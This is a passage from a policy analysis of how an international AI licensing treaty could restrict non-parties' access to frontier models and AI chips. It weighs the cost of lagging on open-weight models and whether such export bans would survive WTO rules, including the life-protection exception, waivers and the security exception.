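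Parties could make access to these restricted models a benefit of membership. A promise to keep such a model from outsiders would be credible, because the developer already withholds it from most customers. Access could also be valuable. Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled experts, so banks and power companies without it would have a harder time finding their weaknesses before attackers did. But the countries that host these developers would have to share the models with every member, including some they do not trust. If they reserved the right to refuse, membership would be worth less.

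### What it costs to be some months behind

A trade ban cannot cut a state off from models whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic reviewed the report that led to the June order and found that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5. One of them was Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot, which publishes the weights of its Kimi models. This suggests that a state outside the treaty could still do much of what its users need. It is not evidence that open-weight models match frontier models on the hardest work, because the tasks were routine and Anthropic had an interest in showing that the order was unnecessary.

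Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. In 2024, using a different method, it had estimated a gap of about a year. Both estimates rely largely on benchmark scores, which may overstate the abilities of open-weight models if their developers train for the tests. The estimates also predate the restricted releases of 2026, so open-weight models may now be further behind the strongest models than behind those on general sale.

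The cost of the delay depends on how fast AI is becoming more useful. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that access to the best models is worth $10 billion a year to a state, and that this value grows by 50% or 100% a year. A state that is always six months behind gets what the best models were worth six months ago. The table shows its loss, in billions of dollars a year.

| Growth in the models' value | 3 months behind | 6 months behind | 12 months behind |
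|---|---|---|---|
| 50% a year | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 100% a year | 1.6 | 2.9 | 5.0 |

If joining costs $3 billion a year, only a delay of about a year would bring the state in at both growth rates. With a three-month delay, the state can replace 84% to 90% of what the ban takes away, so r is higher than in any of the chip examples. These figures assume the state has enough chips to run the open-weight models for everyone who wants them. A chip ban would make that harder, especially as the state's existing chips aged, so a model ban would put more pressure on a holdout if the parties also cut off its supply of chips and its access to rented ones.

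The calculation understates the loss when a state is competing with others. A hospital with a six-month-old model can still treat its patients, but a cyber-defence agency may face attackers who have the newest one. The delay would matter much more to a government worried about security than to its ordinary users. That government might respond by spending more on its own models instead of joining the treaty.

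### Would the parties have to restrict open release?

The tipping-point inequality works differently for models than for chips. A chip supplier outside the treaty with 5% of the market can fill only a small part of the gap, because its output is limited. An outside developer that publishes its weights can supply every holdout at once, because copying a file costs almost nothing. So r would depend on the quality of the best open-weight model from any developer, inside or outside the treaty, however many developers the treaty covered.

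The ban would therefore put little pressure on holdouts unless the parties restricted open release by their own developers. The model licence in the 2023 design would already be hard to reconcile with open release, because it requires the weights to be safe from copying. Models below the threshold could stay open, and holdouts would keep using them.

As a compromise, the parties could let developers publish licensed models after a delay. If the delay were a year, a holdout without another source would lose $3.3 billion to $5 billion a year in the example, instead of $1 billion to $1.6 billion. If the parties banned open release completely, the holdout would fall further behind each year. After two years it would miss out on 56% of the value at the slower growth rate and 75% at the faster one.

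Neither rule would work if a strong developer outside the treaty kept publishing its models. Many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies. If China stayed out, holdouts could use Chinese models while the parties' developers gave up that market. If China joined and accepted the same restriction, there would be few other sources of comparable models. China's membership would therefore strengthen the ban on models more than the membership of many small states would.

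The restriction would also hurt the parties' own users. Some hospitals and companies run open-weight models on their own machines to avoid sending private data to a developer. Academic researchers need the weights to study how models work. A government that valued these uses would give up more by joining, so a clause meant to press holdouts could keep some states out. The supply of open-weight models may shrink even without a treaty. After the June cut-off, Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned that no one should count on companies to keep releasing them.

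### The case for leaving access open

If the treaty's main aim is to stop frontier development from moving abroad, parties have little reason to cut off online services. Using a model online does not involve training one, except when users train a copy on its answers. Parties could deny non-parties model weights and rented computing power for large-scale training, while still letting customers there use models under supervision.

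Supervised access also lets the parties see some of what users in a holdout are doing. Anthropic requires customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days so it can investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. Users who run a downloaded model on their own machines leave no such record with anyone in the treaty. As with rented chips, the parties could also cut the holdout off later, though each year of uninterrupted sales would make a cutoff seem less likely.

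A cut-off would first hurt people who have no say in whether their government joins. Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic* reports that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, complained in June that British researchers had been studying the blocked model, companies testing it and hospitals piloting it. He may have exaggerated the damage, since the models had been out for only three days and Anthropic's older ones remained available. A ban on every model from every party would be much harsher, so the European reaction to this block is only a rough guide to how holdouts would respond.

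That reaction was mostly a call for more European AI. Two French politicians, Bruno Retailleau and Benjamin Haddad, said Europe had to build its own technology. Gitta Kutyniok, a researcher at LMU Munich, wanted a joint European effort like the one that created Airbus. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like Mythos and should secure access through contracts, backed by credible trade threats. If holdouts took his advice, the parties would face the retaliation that can break up a small coalition.

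European companies changed less than the politicians' statements suggest. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* reports that most still put performance ahead of independence from American suppliers. Building a competitor would take years. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen said that Mistral, the leading French developer, had "fallen far behind" and that Europe lacked large data centres and enough power generation. A cut-off would probably help existing rivals before it created new ones. If China were outside the treaty, its developers would gain many of the customers the parties turned away.

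The parties could keep general online services open to non-parties and reserve the restricted models for themselves. Non-parties would lose less than under a full ban, so they would have less reason to join. But developers would keep most of their foreign sales and have less reason to lobby against the treaty, and rival suppliers would gain fewer new customers. The parties could still withdraw the general services from a state that used them to build an unlicensed frontier model.

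## Do WTO rules allow treaty members to ban exports to everyone else?

A ban on selling AI chips to non-parties would break at least two basic rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), so the parties would need an exception to defend it. The exception for measures that protect human life could probably cover a ban designed to stop leakage, if non-parties with equally strict rules could keep trading. A ban designed mainly to pressure holdouts into joining would be much harder to defend. The security exception gives governments more freedom, but its limits are disputed.

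Most of the plausible holdouts could bring a WTO complaint. The WTO has more than 160 members, including China, India, Russia, Israel, Egypt and Taiwan, which belongs as a separate customs territory. North Korea and Iran are not members and have no WTO rights.

### Which rules the ban would break

Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which covers goods, forbids WTO members from banning or restricting imports or exports except through duties, taxes and similar charges. A law that stopped a Dutch company from selling lithography machines to India would clearly breach it. A licensing system that refused applications by default, like the one in the MIRI draft, would probably breach it too.

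Under Article I, a government that gives an advantage to goods bound for one country must give the same advantage to like goods bound for every WTO member. If the United States let chips go freely to Japan, a party to the treaty, but not to Brazil, a non-party, it would deny Brazil that advantage. The OECD also lists Article XIII, which requires import and export limits to treat all countries alike, among the rules that the ozone treaty's trade ban might have broken.

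Model access falls under a different agreement, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Article II of GATS requires equal treatment of services and service suppliers from all WTO members. Each government also lists the sectors it promises to open to foreign suppliers. These rules mostly protect foreign sellers, and GATS has no general rule against restricting exports. If a treaty party stopped its developers from serving a hospital in a non-party, it would harm a buyer, and GATS gives buyers much less protection. A software company in the non-party might argue that it had lost a tool its foreign competitors still had, but this argument is untested.

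An import ban on AI services from uncertified states would be much easier to challenge than an export ban. It would treat foreign sellers unequally and could also break a country's promises to open particular service sectors. In 2005, in a case Antigua and Barbuda brought against US laws on online betting, the WTO's appeal judges found that the United States had unintentionally opened its market for gambling services, and that a complete ban on remote supply amounted to a quota of zero.

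It is less clear which agreement covers model weights. A drive full of weights is a good when it crosses a border, but a download might count as a service. Trager and colleagues assume that trade law applies to AI because earlier rulings applied existing commitments to new technologies. They acknowledge that this is debatable, since no WTO agreement deals specifically with AI.

### Why the AI treaty would not settle the matter

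The parties could agree to restrict trade among themselves, but a non-party would keep its WTO rights. Under Article 30 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if one state belongs to two treaties and another belongs to only one of them, the treaty they share governs their relations. If Japan joined the AI treaty and India did not, India could still hold Japan to the WTO agreements, and Japan could not defend an export ban by citing the newer treaty.

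The AI treaty might not even influence how a WTO panel, which gives the first ruling in a dispute, reads the trade rules. In 2006, a panel judging Europe's delays in approving genetically modified crops ruled that it did not have to take into account a UN protocol on biosafety, which none of the complaining states had ratified.

In the 1998 case known as US–Shrimp, the WTO Appellate Body, which hears appeals from panels, was more willing to consider outside treaties. To decide whether sea turtles were an "exhaustible natural resource", it consulted UN treaties on the law of the sea and biological diversity, although the United States, whose law was under challenge, had ratified neither. An AI treaty could similarly serve as evidence that many governments consider unlicensed frontier development dangerous, without binding the complaining state.

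The AI treaty could have its own dispute procedure, but a non-party would not have to use it. The OECD reports that in 1996 the WTO's environment committee suggested that states consider settling disputes over a treaty's trade measures under that treaty first. The suggestion covered only disputes between parties, and Mexico still insisted on its right to bring trade complaints to the WTO.

### Whose life the exception protects

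Article XX of GATT excuses measures that serve certain listed aims, and Article XIV of GATS does the same for services. The Appellate Body applies Article XX in two steps. It first checks whether the measure fits one of the listed aims, then whether the government applies it consistently with the article's opening words, which forbid disguised restrictions on trade and "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail".

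An AI ban would most naturally rely on paragraph (b), which covers measures necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health. The ozone treaty had an easier option in paragraph (g), which covers measures "relating to" the conservation of exhaustible natural resources, because the OECD counts the ozone layer as such a resource. The United States won the first step of US–Shrimp under paragraph (g), where it had to show only a close and genuine connection between its law and saving turtles. An AI ban under paragraph (b) would have to meet the stricter test of necessity.

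The treaty's parties would have to show that the danger is real, but not that every expert agrees about it. In a 2001 case over France's ban on asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body said that a government may rely in good faith on a respected minority opinion among scientists. There is much more evidence that asbestos kills people than that an unlicensed AI model would. The parties' case would be strongest if they could point to tests in which models helped with cyberattacks or making weapons.

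It is also disputed whether a government may use the exception to protect life outside its territory. In 1991 a GATT panel said it may not, in a dispute over American rules to protect dolphins from tuna fishing, but GATT members never adopted the ruling. The Appellate Body left the question open in US–Shrimp because the turtles swam through American waters, which gave the United States enough of a connection to them.

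An AI export ban should pass this test easily. A model trained in a non-party could be used against people in the parties, so the parties would be protecting their own populations. Their case would be weaker if they claimed to be protecting the non-party's citizens from the lax rules of their own government.

### Would the ban count as necessary?

To decide whether a measure is necessary, the Appellate Body weighs how important the measure's aim is, how much the measure contributes to that aim and how severely it restricts trade. It then considers whether a less restrictive alternative was reasonably available.

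The Appellate Body developed this test in 2000, in a case about beef sales in South Korea. The government made shops choose between selling Korean and imported beef, to stop them from passing off cheap imports as Korean. The Appellate Body found that South Korea had not shown why inspections and fines, which it used against other kinds of fraud, would not work for beef. It also said that "necessary" is much closer in meaning to "indispensable" than to "helpful".

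The 2005 gambling case clarified that the complaining state has to propose an alternative to the trade restriction. The defending government can then show that the alternative would be too burdensome or would not give the protection it wants, but it does not have to rule out every conceivable alternative.

Preventing mass deaths is as important an aim as a government can have, so an AI export ban would do well on the first factor. But a complete embargo is about as restrictive as a measure can be. The result would therefore depend mostly on how much the ban contributes to safety and on the alternatives the holdout proposed.

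How much a trade ban contributes to its goal varies from one holdout to another. In a 2007 case over Brazil's ban on imported retreaded tyres, the Appellate Body accepted that a ban may take time to work and that a government can rely on well-supported forecasts, but it still expected the ban to make a material contribution. Banning chip exports to a country would contribute little if that country could rent all the computing power it wanted from party states. The parties would strengthen their case by closing the rental market to it as well.

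Supervised sales are probably the best alternative to a ban that a holdout could propose. It could offer to accept chips only in data centres that inspectors could visit, or to certify their end use as buyers of Schedule 3 chemicals do. Canada similarly argued against France's asbestos ban that workers could use asbestos safely under controls, but the Appellate Body replied that this would not achieve France's aim of halting the spread of the risk. Parties to an AI treaty could likewise say that they want to prevent all unlicensed frontier development, and that a state could expel its inspectors after the chips arrived.

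The holdout could answer that the parties themselves allow some unlicensed development, because the 2023 design exempts AI that governments build for their militaries and intelligence services. A panel might then conclude that the parties had not chosen a zero-risk standard, and consider supervised sales more seriously as an alternative to the ban.

The necessity test would probably give different results for different goods and services. The table gives a rough judgement for each, assuming the parties restricted the same activities at home.

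| What the parties withhold | Contribution to safety | Alternative a holdout could propose | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips in large numbers | Large if the holdout has few other sources | Sales to inspected data centres | Probably necessary |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Large and lasting | Certificates that factories make other chips | Probably necessary |
| Chips for phones and laptops | Small | Restricting only AI chips | Probably not necessary |
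| Weights of the most dangerous models | Large, because no one can recall a copy | Supervised online access | Probably necessary |
| General online services | Small | Cutting off customers who misuse them | Probably not necessary |

MIRI's clause on ordinary advanced chips would therefore be among the hardest to defend.

China's experience shows why parties must also impose restrictions at home. It limited exports of rare earths and other raw materials, partly on the ground that mining and processing them caused pollution. The WTO rejected this defence in 2012 and 2014. The export limits did not restrain Chinese industry in the same way, and they helped it by keeping materials in China. An AI treaty that denied chips to non-parties while its own licensing system approved every application would have much the same flaw.

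### What US–Shrimp requires of a ban

US–Shrimp is the closest precedent for a trade ban that depends on another government's laws. Shrimp trawlers often drown sea turtles, and a 1989 US law banned imports of shrimp caught in ways that could harm the turtles. To avoid the ban, most exporting countries had to require trawlers to use turtle excluder devices, grids that let turtles escape from the net. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban at the WTO.

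The panel in US–Shrimp ruled that a government could never make access to its market depend on an exporting country's policies. The Appellate Body rejected that ruling in 1998. It observed that many measures covered by Article XX's exceptions would impose such conditions to some degree, so the panel's reading would make most of the exceptions useless. This helps the case for non-party bans, but the dispute concerned imports, and no ruling has yet applied the same reasoning to a state that withholds its own exports to change another government's policy.

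The United States still lost because of how it applied the law. Officials looked only for rules that were essentially the same as the American ones, whatever else a country did to protect turtles. The Appellate Body called the law's "intended and actual coercive effect" on foreign governments perhaps its most conspicuous flaw. A holdout would quote that passage against any AI trade ban whose drafters had openly said they wanted to force states to join.

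The United States also refused shrimp from trawlers that used the approved devices if they fished in the waters of an uncertified country. The Appellate Body found this hard to reconcile with the aim of protecting turtles, since those trawlers were as safe for turtles as American ones. This reasoning is a serious problem for the plan by Trager and colleagues, which certifies whole jurisdictions, so a careful company in an uncertified state would be refused chips because of its government's laws.

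The parties could reply that chips differ from shrimp. The way a shrimp was caught can't change after it is sold, but a chip's owner can later use it for something else, and only a government with working rules can prevent that. This is a reasonable argument for certifying states when the parties sell large numbers of chips. It would be much weaker for an import ban on an ordinary AI product, because a buyer could test the product itself.

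A ban would need a compliance exception like the one in the ozone treaty. The OECD lists that exception among the features that would help defend the ozone treaty at the WTO, because parties do not discriminate on membership alone. Under a similar exception, the parties to an AI treaty would have to allow chip exports to any state that licensed frontier development as strictly as they did, even if it never signed. This would matter most for Taiwan, a WTO member that could not sign and would otherwise be punished for something it had no power to change.

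The exception would weaken the pressure to join the treaty but not the pressure to license AI, which is the treaty's real aim. The parties could probably require an applicant to admit inspectors, but not to pay the treaty's dues or vote with them on unrelated matters.

### Negotiating first, and treating outsiders fairly

The United States had also failed to negotiate seriously with the four complaining countries before it stopped their exports in May 1996. It offered them talks only after it had finished work on a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas that September. It had given some Caribbean and western Atlantic countries three years to adapt, while others had about four months.

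The United States changed its guidelines to accept programmes that were comparable in effectiveness, and it opened talks with countries around the Indian Ocean. Malaysia argued that this was not enough and took the case back to the WTO Appellate Body, which ruled against Malaysia in 2001. A government must try in good faith to reach an agreement, but it does not have to succeed, because otherwise any country could keep its trade by refusing to sign.

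This means that a holdout could not defeat an AI treaty's trade ban by walking out of the talks, as long as it had been included in them. MIRI's later version, in which the United States and China would at first control the council, would be vulnerable to a WTO challenge if the two countries wrote the rules alone and then applied them to everyone else. Trager and colleagues suggest that a core group manage the process with input from all UN states, which would be safer. They also suggest starting with a smaller set of states if necessary, but that group would need to show that it had made a serious offer to the others.

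The parties might want to give founding members a three-year grace period to set up regulators and latecomers only a few months. After US–Shrimp, they would need a safety-related reason for the difference.

The Appellate Body also objected to how officials made decisions. Countries that applied for certification had no formal chance to answer the arguments against them and received no written reasons if they were refused. An AI agency that relied on secret intelligence reports would have the same problem. It would at least have to tell applicants what it suspected, let them reply, and explain its decision.

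Exempting friendly countries would also make a ban harder to defend. In the tyre case, Brazil lost at this second step partly because it had exempted its partners in the Mercosur trade bloc for reasons unrelated to health. If the United States kept selling chips to a friendly non-party that had no licensing system, it would weaken its defence against complaints from every other non-party.

The same rules would help a state that joined the treaty and still could not buy chips. Because that state would have accepted the licences and inspections, the exporting government could no longer justify its refusal as protection against unlicensed development and would have to invoke the security exception. In principle, WTO law raises the chance that joining will restore a state's supply (p in the earlier inequality), but its enforcement is too weak for a government to rely on.

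### The legal case by Trager and colleagues

In an appendix to their 2023 design, Trager and colleagues conclude that, at first sight, import and export controls on AI are compatible with trade law. They rely on the general and security exceptions, and also argue that the controls would be legitimate technical barriers to trade.

The last argument is weak for an export ban because the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers rules about what a product must be like or how it must be made, whereas a rule that a chip may go to Japan but not to Brazil concerns only its destination. Even if the agreement applied, complying with it would not excuse a breach of GATT, because a measure has to comply with both.

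Trager and colleagues also note that the technical barriers agreement favours rules based on international standards, which their proposed IAIO could set. In a 2012 dispute over dolphin-safe tuna labels, the Appellate Body held that a body that admits new members only by invitation is not an international standards body. The IAIO could meet this condition if any WTO member could join on the same terms, but a closed group of chip-exporting countries could not.

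Their discussion of necessity is more careful. They say the aim is clearly important, and that the ban's contribution to it and the availability of alternatives would depend on the ban's design. They suggest the controls would probably pass if they were effective, because they would follow internationally agreed standards. But the complaints would come from states that had not agreed to those standards. Agreement on how to develop AI safely would also not show that an embargo was the least restrictive way to spread those rules.

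The OECD also suggested, more cautiously, that a WTO panel might presume an international consensus on the ozone treaty's trade measures unless the complainant showed otherwise. By then, the ozone treaty had 163 parties and expert panels that regularly assessed its science and economics. The parties to an AI treaty with twenty members could not expect the same presumption, but they could strengthen their case by setting up an independent scientific panel and publishing the alternatives they considered and rejected before choosing a ban.

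The condition that the controls be effective also leaves much of the question unanswered, because a panel would examine effectiveness as part of its review. The appendix cites the ban on arbitrary discrimination but never applies it to certificates for whole jurisdictions. In US–Shrimp, the United States argued that an important conservation goal could justify treating countries differently, but the Appellate Body ruled that the goal did not excuse the way the law was applied. The treaty's parties would still have to treat similar states alike, however serious the dangers of AI.

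### Why nobody has challenged a treaty's ban on non-parties

No state appears to have brought a WTO complaint against an environmental treaty's ban on trade with non-parties. The OECD had found none by 1997 and thought that governments were reluctant to question a treaty that many others had signed. A non-party that followed the ozone treaty's rules could also ask for an exemption from its trade ban, which was much easier than filing a WTO complaint.

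Few states had enough at stake to challenge the ozone treaty's trade bans at the WTO. The OECD noted that only 72 countries had accepted the treaty's Copenhagen amendment by 1997, which left many possible complainants, but they were losing almost no trade. *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol*, a chapter by WTO staff, says that the rules on non-parties became less relevant once every state had joined, and that the Kigali Amendment has made them significant again. A state still outside the amendment when its HFC trade ban starts in 2033 will have a better reason to complain than most earlier non-parties had.

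In 2000, the European Union complained to the WTO that Chile had closed its ports to European ships that caught swordfish in the high seas nearby. The two sides settled before any panel heard the case, according to IISD (2003), a research institute on sustainable development. Chile had adopted this conservation measure on its own rather than under a treaty.

The absence of WTO complaints against non-party bans is weak evidence that they are legal. De Anzizu, whose 2023 note advised negotiators on the plastics treaty, observes that WTO members have repeatedly joined treaties with such clauses. This shows that those governments accepted the clauses, but states outside the treaties had no say. An AI ban would affect goods worth billions of dollars, and its targets might include governments that often file WTO complaints. China filed one against American chip controls in December 2022.

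However, a successful complaint might have little effect. The United States has blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019. A government that loses before a panel can therefore keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing. In Global Affairs Canada's *Statements of Canada* (2024), Canada regretted that two years of talks had not restored a working system and recommended a temporary arrangement under which governments agree to use arbitrators for appeals.

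The European Union, Japan and China have joined that arrangement, but the United States has not. China could therefore obtain a binding ruling against a European ban on sales of ASML's machines, and could eventually get permission to retaliate against European exports. It could not do the same to the United States over a ban on Nvidia's chips. The parties that had accepted WTO law most fully would face the most legal risk, which could make them less willing to carry out the ban.

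### The plastics-treaty talks

The UN talks on a treaty to end plastic pollution are the most recent attempt to write a non-party clause into a large environmental agreement. Before the second round in 2023, de Anzizu counted the European Union, Norway, Georgia, Ecuador, Monaco and the Cook Islands among those proposing one, along with the High Ambition Coalition, a group of states that wanted a strong treaty. The proposers hoped the clause would encourage states to ratify and stop producers outside the treaty from undercutting those inside it.

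De Anzizu argues that WTO rules do not prevent treaty clauses that restrict trade with non-parties, but that these restrictions should mirror those between parties because they could otherwise look discriminatory or protectionist. She also suggests that negotiators consider banning imports from non-parties of any plastic, ingredient or waste that the treaty covers. The two recommendations are consistent only if the parties ban the same goods among themselves or let non-parties with equivalent rules keep trading.

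The MIRI draft has a similar problem, since it presumes approval for chip sales to parties and denial for sales to everyone else. If the draft applied the same safety conditions to all buyers, it would be easier to defend, but a non-party that met the conditions would have less reason to join.

The larger dispute in the plastics talks was over what the treaty should cover. Many oil-producing states wanted it to deal mainly with waste, while the coalition also wanted limits on production and harmful chemicals. Without such limits, a non-party ban would have little to protect. The talks broke up without a treaty in Busan in December 2024 and again in Geneva in August 2025. Governments met again in February 2026, but only for a day, to elect a new chair. The clause has therefore not had a legal test. The talks also suggest that negotiators of an AI treaty cannot settle how to treat outsiders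 until they agree on what the parties must do.

### Asking the WTO for a waiver

The safest legal route is to ask WTO members to waive the rules in advance. Article IX of the agreement that set up the WTO allows this in exceptional circumstances. A waiver must state its terms and an end date, and members must review it every year if it lasts more than one year.

The best precedent is the Kimberley Process, a scheme to keep conflict diamonds, which finance rebel wars, out of legal trade. In the 1990s, rebels in Sierra Leone and Angola paid for weapons with rough diamonds. Governments, diamond companies and campaigners responded with the scheme, which began in 2003. Each participating government checks that its exports are free of conflict diamonds, seals them in tamper-resistant containers and attaches a certificate. Participants may not trade rough diamonds with countries outside the scheme.

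The Kimberley Process bans both imports and exports of rough diamonds between participants and non-participants, which raised the same legal questions as an AI ban would. Some governments thought the general or security exceptions already covered it. Others wanted certainty, and in May 2003 the WTO's General Council, in which every member has a seat, granted a waiver from GATT Articles I, XI and XIII. The waiver's text left open whether the diamond controls would have been legal without it. Supporters of an AI waiver could copy that wording, so that asking for one would not look like an admission that the ban was illegal.

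WTO members have extended the diamond waiver several times, and Global Affairs Canada lists a request for another extension on the General Council's agenda for December 2024. Britain still cites the waiver as a justification for its diamond rules in its entry in a WTO database of trade restrictions, *Royaume-Uni #6487 (v.4)*.

The Kimberley Process, which regulates trade in rough diamonds, has also enforced its ban on a WTO member without provoking a lawsuit. In 2004 it removed the Republic of Congo because the country was exporting far more diamonds than it could account for. Congo tightened its controls and was readmitted in 2007. The case suggests that a legally secure ban can change a government's behaviour, though tracking diamonds is a much smaller demand than licensing frontier AI.

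If the treaty restricted AI services, an AI waiver would have to suspend parts of GATS, which the diamond waiver did not. WTO members can do this, and have already waived GATS rules until 2030 to let governments favour service suppliers from the poorest countries.

The main difficulty would be getting a waiver approved. The WTO normally grants waivers by consensus, so any member at the meeting can block a request by objecting. Few governments wanted to defend the trade in conflict diamonds, and the main producing and trading countries supported the Kimberley scheme to restrict it. The likely targets of an AI ban, however, are WTO members and could object. If consensus fails, the rules allow a vote, which requires the support of three-quarters of all members, or roughly 125. Governments have almost always avoided voting, partly because each of them might lose the next vote.

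The parties would have the best chance of getting a waiver if they asked early, before most states had decided whether to join. They could limit the request to AI chips and the equipment for making them, and promise to keep trading with any state that had equivalent rules. Many governments without an AI industry might accept that, especially if the treaty also offered them help with licensing. But a waiver expires, and a large holdout that had allowed the first one could block its renewal just as the ban was starting to hurt.

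## Does the WTO's security exception cover such a ban?

If the parties had no waiver and doubted that the exception for protecting life would cover their ban, they would turn to the security exception in GATT Article XXI. It gives them a fairly good defence against a complaint from a state with which they are close to armed conflict, and a nearly complete one if the Security Council orders the ban. It gives them very little defence against a complaint from a friendly state that has not joined the treaty.

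Paragraph (a) of Article XXI lets a government keep security information secret. Paragraph (b) lets it take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action (i) relates to fissionable materials, such as enriched uranium, (ii) relates to trade in arms or in other goods meant to supply a military establishment, or (iii) is "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations". Paragraph (c) lets it carry out its duties under the UN Charter to maintain international peace and security.

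Article XXI has no equivalent of the opening words of Article XX, which forbid arbitrary discrimination. A government that met Article XXI's terms could refuse chips to one state and sell them to a similar one. The United States could not discriminate in this way under Article XX when it restricted shrimp imports.

GATS Article XIV bis contains almost the same exception for services, so a ban on model access would raise the same questions as a ban on chips. Its military heading covers services that provision a military establishment.

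### How much the government decides for itself

The United States holds that no panel may review a government's use of this exception. The US Trade Representative's *Third Party Submission of the United States of America* (2019) calls the clause "self-judging". On this reading, the words "which it considers" leave everything that follows to the government, and a panel can only record that the government has invoked the clause. Any ban on trade with non-parties would then be lawful as soon as the exporting states cited security, and so would any embargo that a non-party imposed in return on the same grounds.

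According to *Security Exceptions* (2025), a Jean Monnet Program course reader, no panel had interpreted Article XXI before April 2019. The first panel to do so considered Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing its territory to Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. From 2016 such goods had to enter Russia from Belarus, with seals and registration cards, and Russia banned some of them. Russia argued that citing the emergency with Ukraine was enough to end the case.

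The WTO panel disagreed. It reasoned that the three headings in paragraph (b) exist to limit a government's freedom, and that they would limit nothing if the government also decided whether its action fell under one of them. The panel found support in the drafting history. In 1947 the American delegation had split over the clause. Some delegates wanted each state to interpret the exception for itself, but others feared that governments would abuse this power, and they won a vote. An American delegate then told the other negotiators that a looser text would "permit anything under the sun".

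The same delegate also said things that partly support the present American position. He said that nobody could accuse a state of breaking the rules if it had acted under the exception, although a state harmed by the action could still seek redress. A state shut out of trade might then be compensated without any finding that the ban was illegal.

The panel divided the decision between the government and itself as follows.

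| Question | Who decides | What a panel checks |
|---|---|---|
| Does the action fall under one of the three headings? | The panel | The facts, in full |
| What are the state's essential security interests? | The government | Whether it has described them well enough to show they are genuine |
| Does the action protect those interests? | The government | Whether the link is plausible |
| Is the action necessary? | The government | Nothing |

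The difference in the last row makes Article XXI far easier to satisfy than Article XX, under which a non-party could defeat a ban by proposing a less restrictive alternative.

Russia won its WTO dispute with Ukraine over transit restrictions. The UN General Assembly had recognised an armed conflict between the two countries by the end of 2016, so the panel readily found an emergency. Russia barely explained its security interests, describing only a "hypothetical" country with unrest near its border, but the panel accepted this because the real situation was obvious. Ukraine argued that Russia was actually punishing it for its trade agreement with the European Union. The panel replied that the agreement was part of the same quarrel. A government can therefore have mixed motives and still succeed, which suggests that the parties to an AI treaty could invoke the exception even if they admitted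 that they also wanted the target to join.

However, the panel also found that ordinary political or economic disputes are not emergencies unless they raise defence, military or public-order concerns. The further a situation is from armed conflict, the more precisely a government must explain which interests are at stake. A government may not relabel its trade interests as security interests. Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen (2021), in *Separating the political from the economic*, read the ruling as opening the way for future panels to review abuses of the exception.

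### The rulings of 2020 and 2022

In the second case, Qatar complained that Saudi Arabia had let a pirate broadcaster, beoutQ, steal sports programmes from the Qatari company beIN. Saudi Arabia had cut all ties with Qatar in 2017. In 2020 the panel found that Saudi Arabia had broken the WTO's agreement on intellectual property by taking measures that kept beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers and by not prosecuting beoutQ. The agreement's security clause has the same wording as the one in GATT, and the panel applied the test from the Russian case.

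The WTO panel in *Saudi Arabia* accepted that cutting ties with Qatar was an emergency. It excused the obstacles to hiring lawyers because they fitted a policy of ending all contact with Qataris. It did not excuse Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a pirate who also harmed European and American rights holders, because protecting him had no plausible link to Saudi security. Sanklecha's (2020) *A Look at the WTO Panel Report in 'Saudi Arabia'* describes this as the first time in the trading system's 73 years that a panel had rejected a security defence. The plausibility test is therefore weak but has some effect. A ban on cheap phone chips might fail it if the parties defended the ban as a way to stop frontier training.

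The rulings of December 2022 were much harder on governments. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye had challenged the American tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium. The United States said that excess steelmaking capacity worldwide endangered an industry its military relied on. The panel on China's complaint concluded that the tariffs were not "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations" (WTO, 2022), and the other three panels agreed. The panels thought an emergency had to be comparable to a war in its effect on international relations. All four recommended that the United States bring its tariffs into line with the rules, according to Third World Network, an advocacy group.

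Later that month another panel ruled on an American order that goods from Hong Kong carry the label "China", which Washington had issued after Beijing imposed a national security law on the territory. The panel took American concerns about human rights there seriously but held that an emergency means a breakdown, or near-breakdown, in relations. The United States was still trading and cooperating with Hong Kong and China in many areas, so relations had not reached that point. Völkerrechtsblog's *Crossfire Commerce* points out that these later panels all referred to the framework from the Russian case. They formally left the government the same choices, but made it much harder to show the emergency on which those choices depend.

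### A ban aimed at a military rival

If the parties banned chip sales to Russia while it was fighting in Ukraine, a panel would probably accept the ban without much inquiry. A ban on sales to China would be harder to defend. Under the Russian ruling, an emergency includes latent armed conflict and "heightened tension or crisis", and the parties could point to the military build-up around Taiwan. Under the Hong Kong ruling, China could point to its continuing trade with the United States and the two governments' agreement to warn each other of AI incidents. The invitation to join the treaty would also help China's case, since states whose relations have broken down rarely negotiate a common licensing system.

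The parties could avoid this difficulty by relying on the military-supply heading, which requires no emergency. It covers goods sold "directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment". The United States relied on it in 1949, when Czechoslovakia complained about American export controls on goods with possible military uses. The governments in GATT rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1. That was a political vote at the start of the Cold War, without a panel's reasoning, and long before the 2019 ruling that panels can review whether a heading applies.

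There is no ruling yet on whether AI chips come under this heading. A sale to an army's data centre clearly does, and the word "indirectly" should cover a sale to a contractor that works for the army. A sale to a hospital does not, at least at the time of sale. The exporting government could reply that chips are easy to resell and that their owner can put them to military use at any time. But the clause applies according to the purpose of the trade, and a panel would look for a "close and genuine relationship of ends and means", in the words of the Russian ruling. A panel might accept that relationship for large orders in a country whose army uses commercial data centres, but it would be much less likely to accept it for every order from every buyer.

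The plan by Trager and colleagues exempts military AI, which weakens the argument further. A holdout could end the ban by licensing its civilian developers, and its army could then use the imported chips as it liked. It would be hard to persuade a panel that such a ban was about military supplies.

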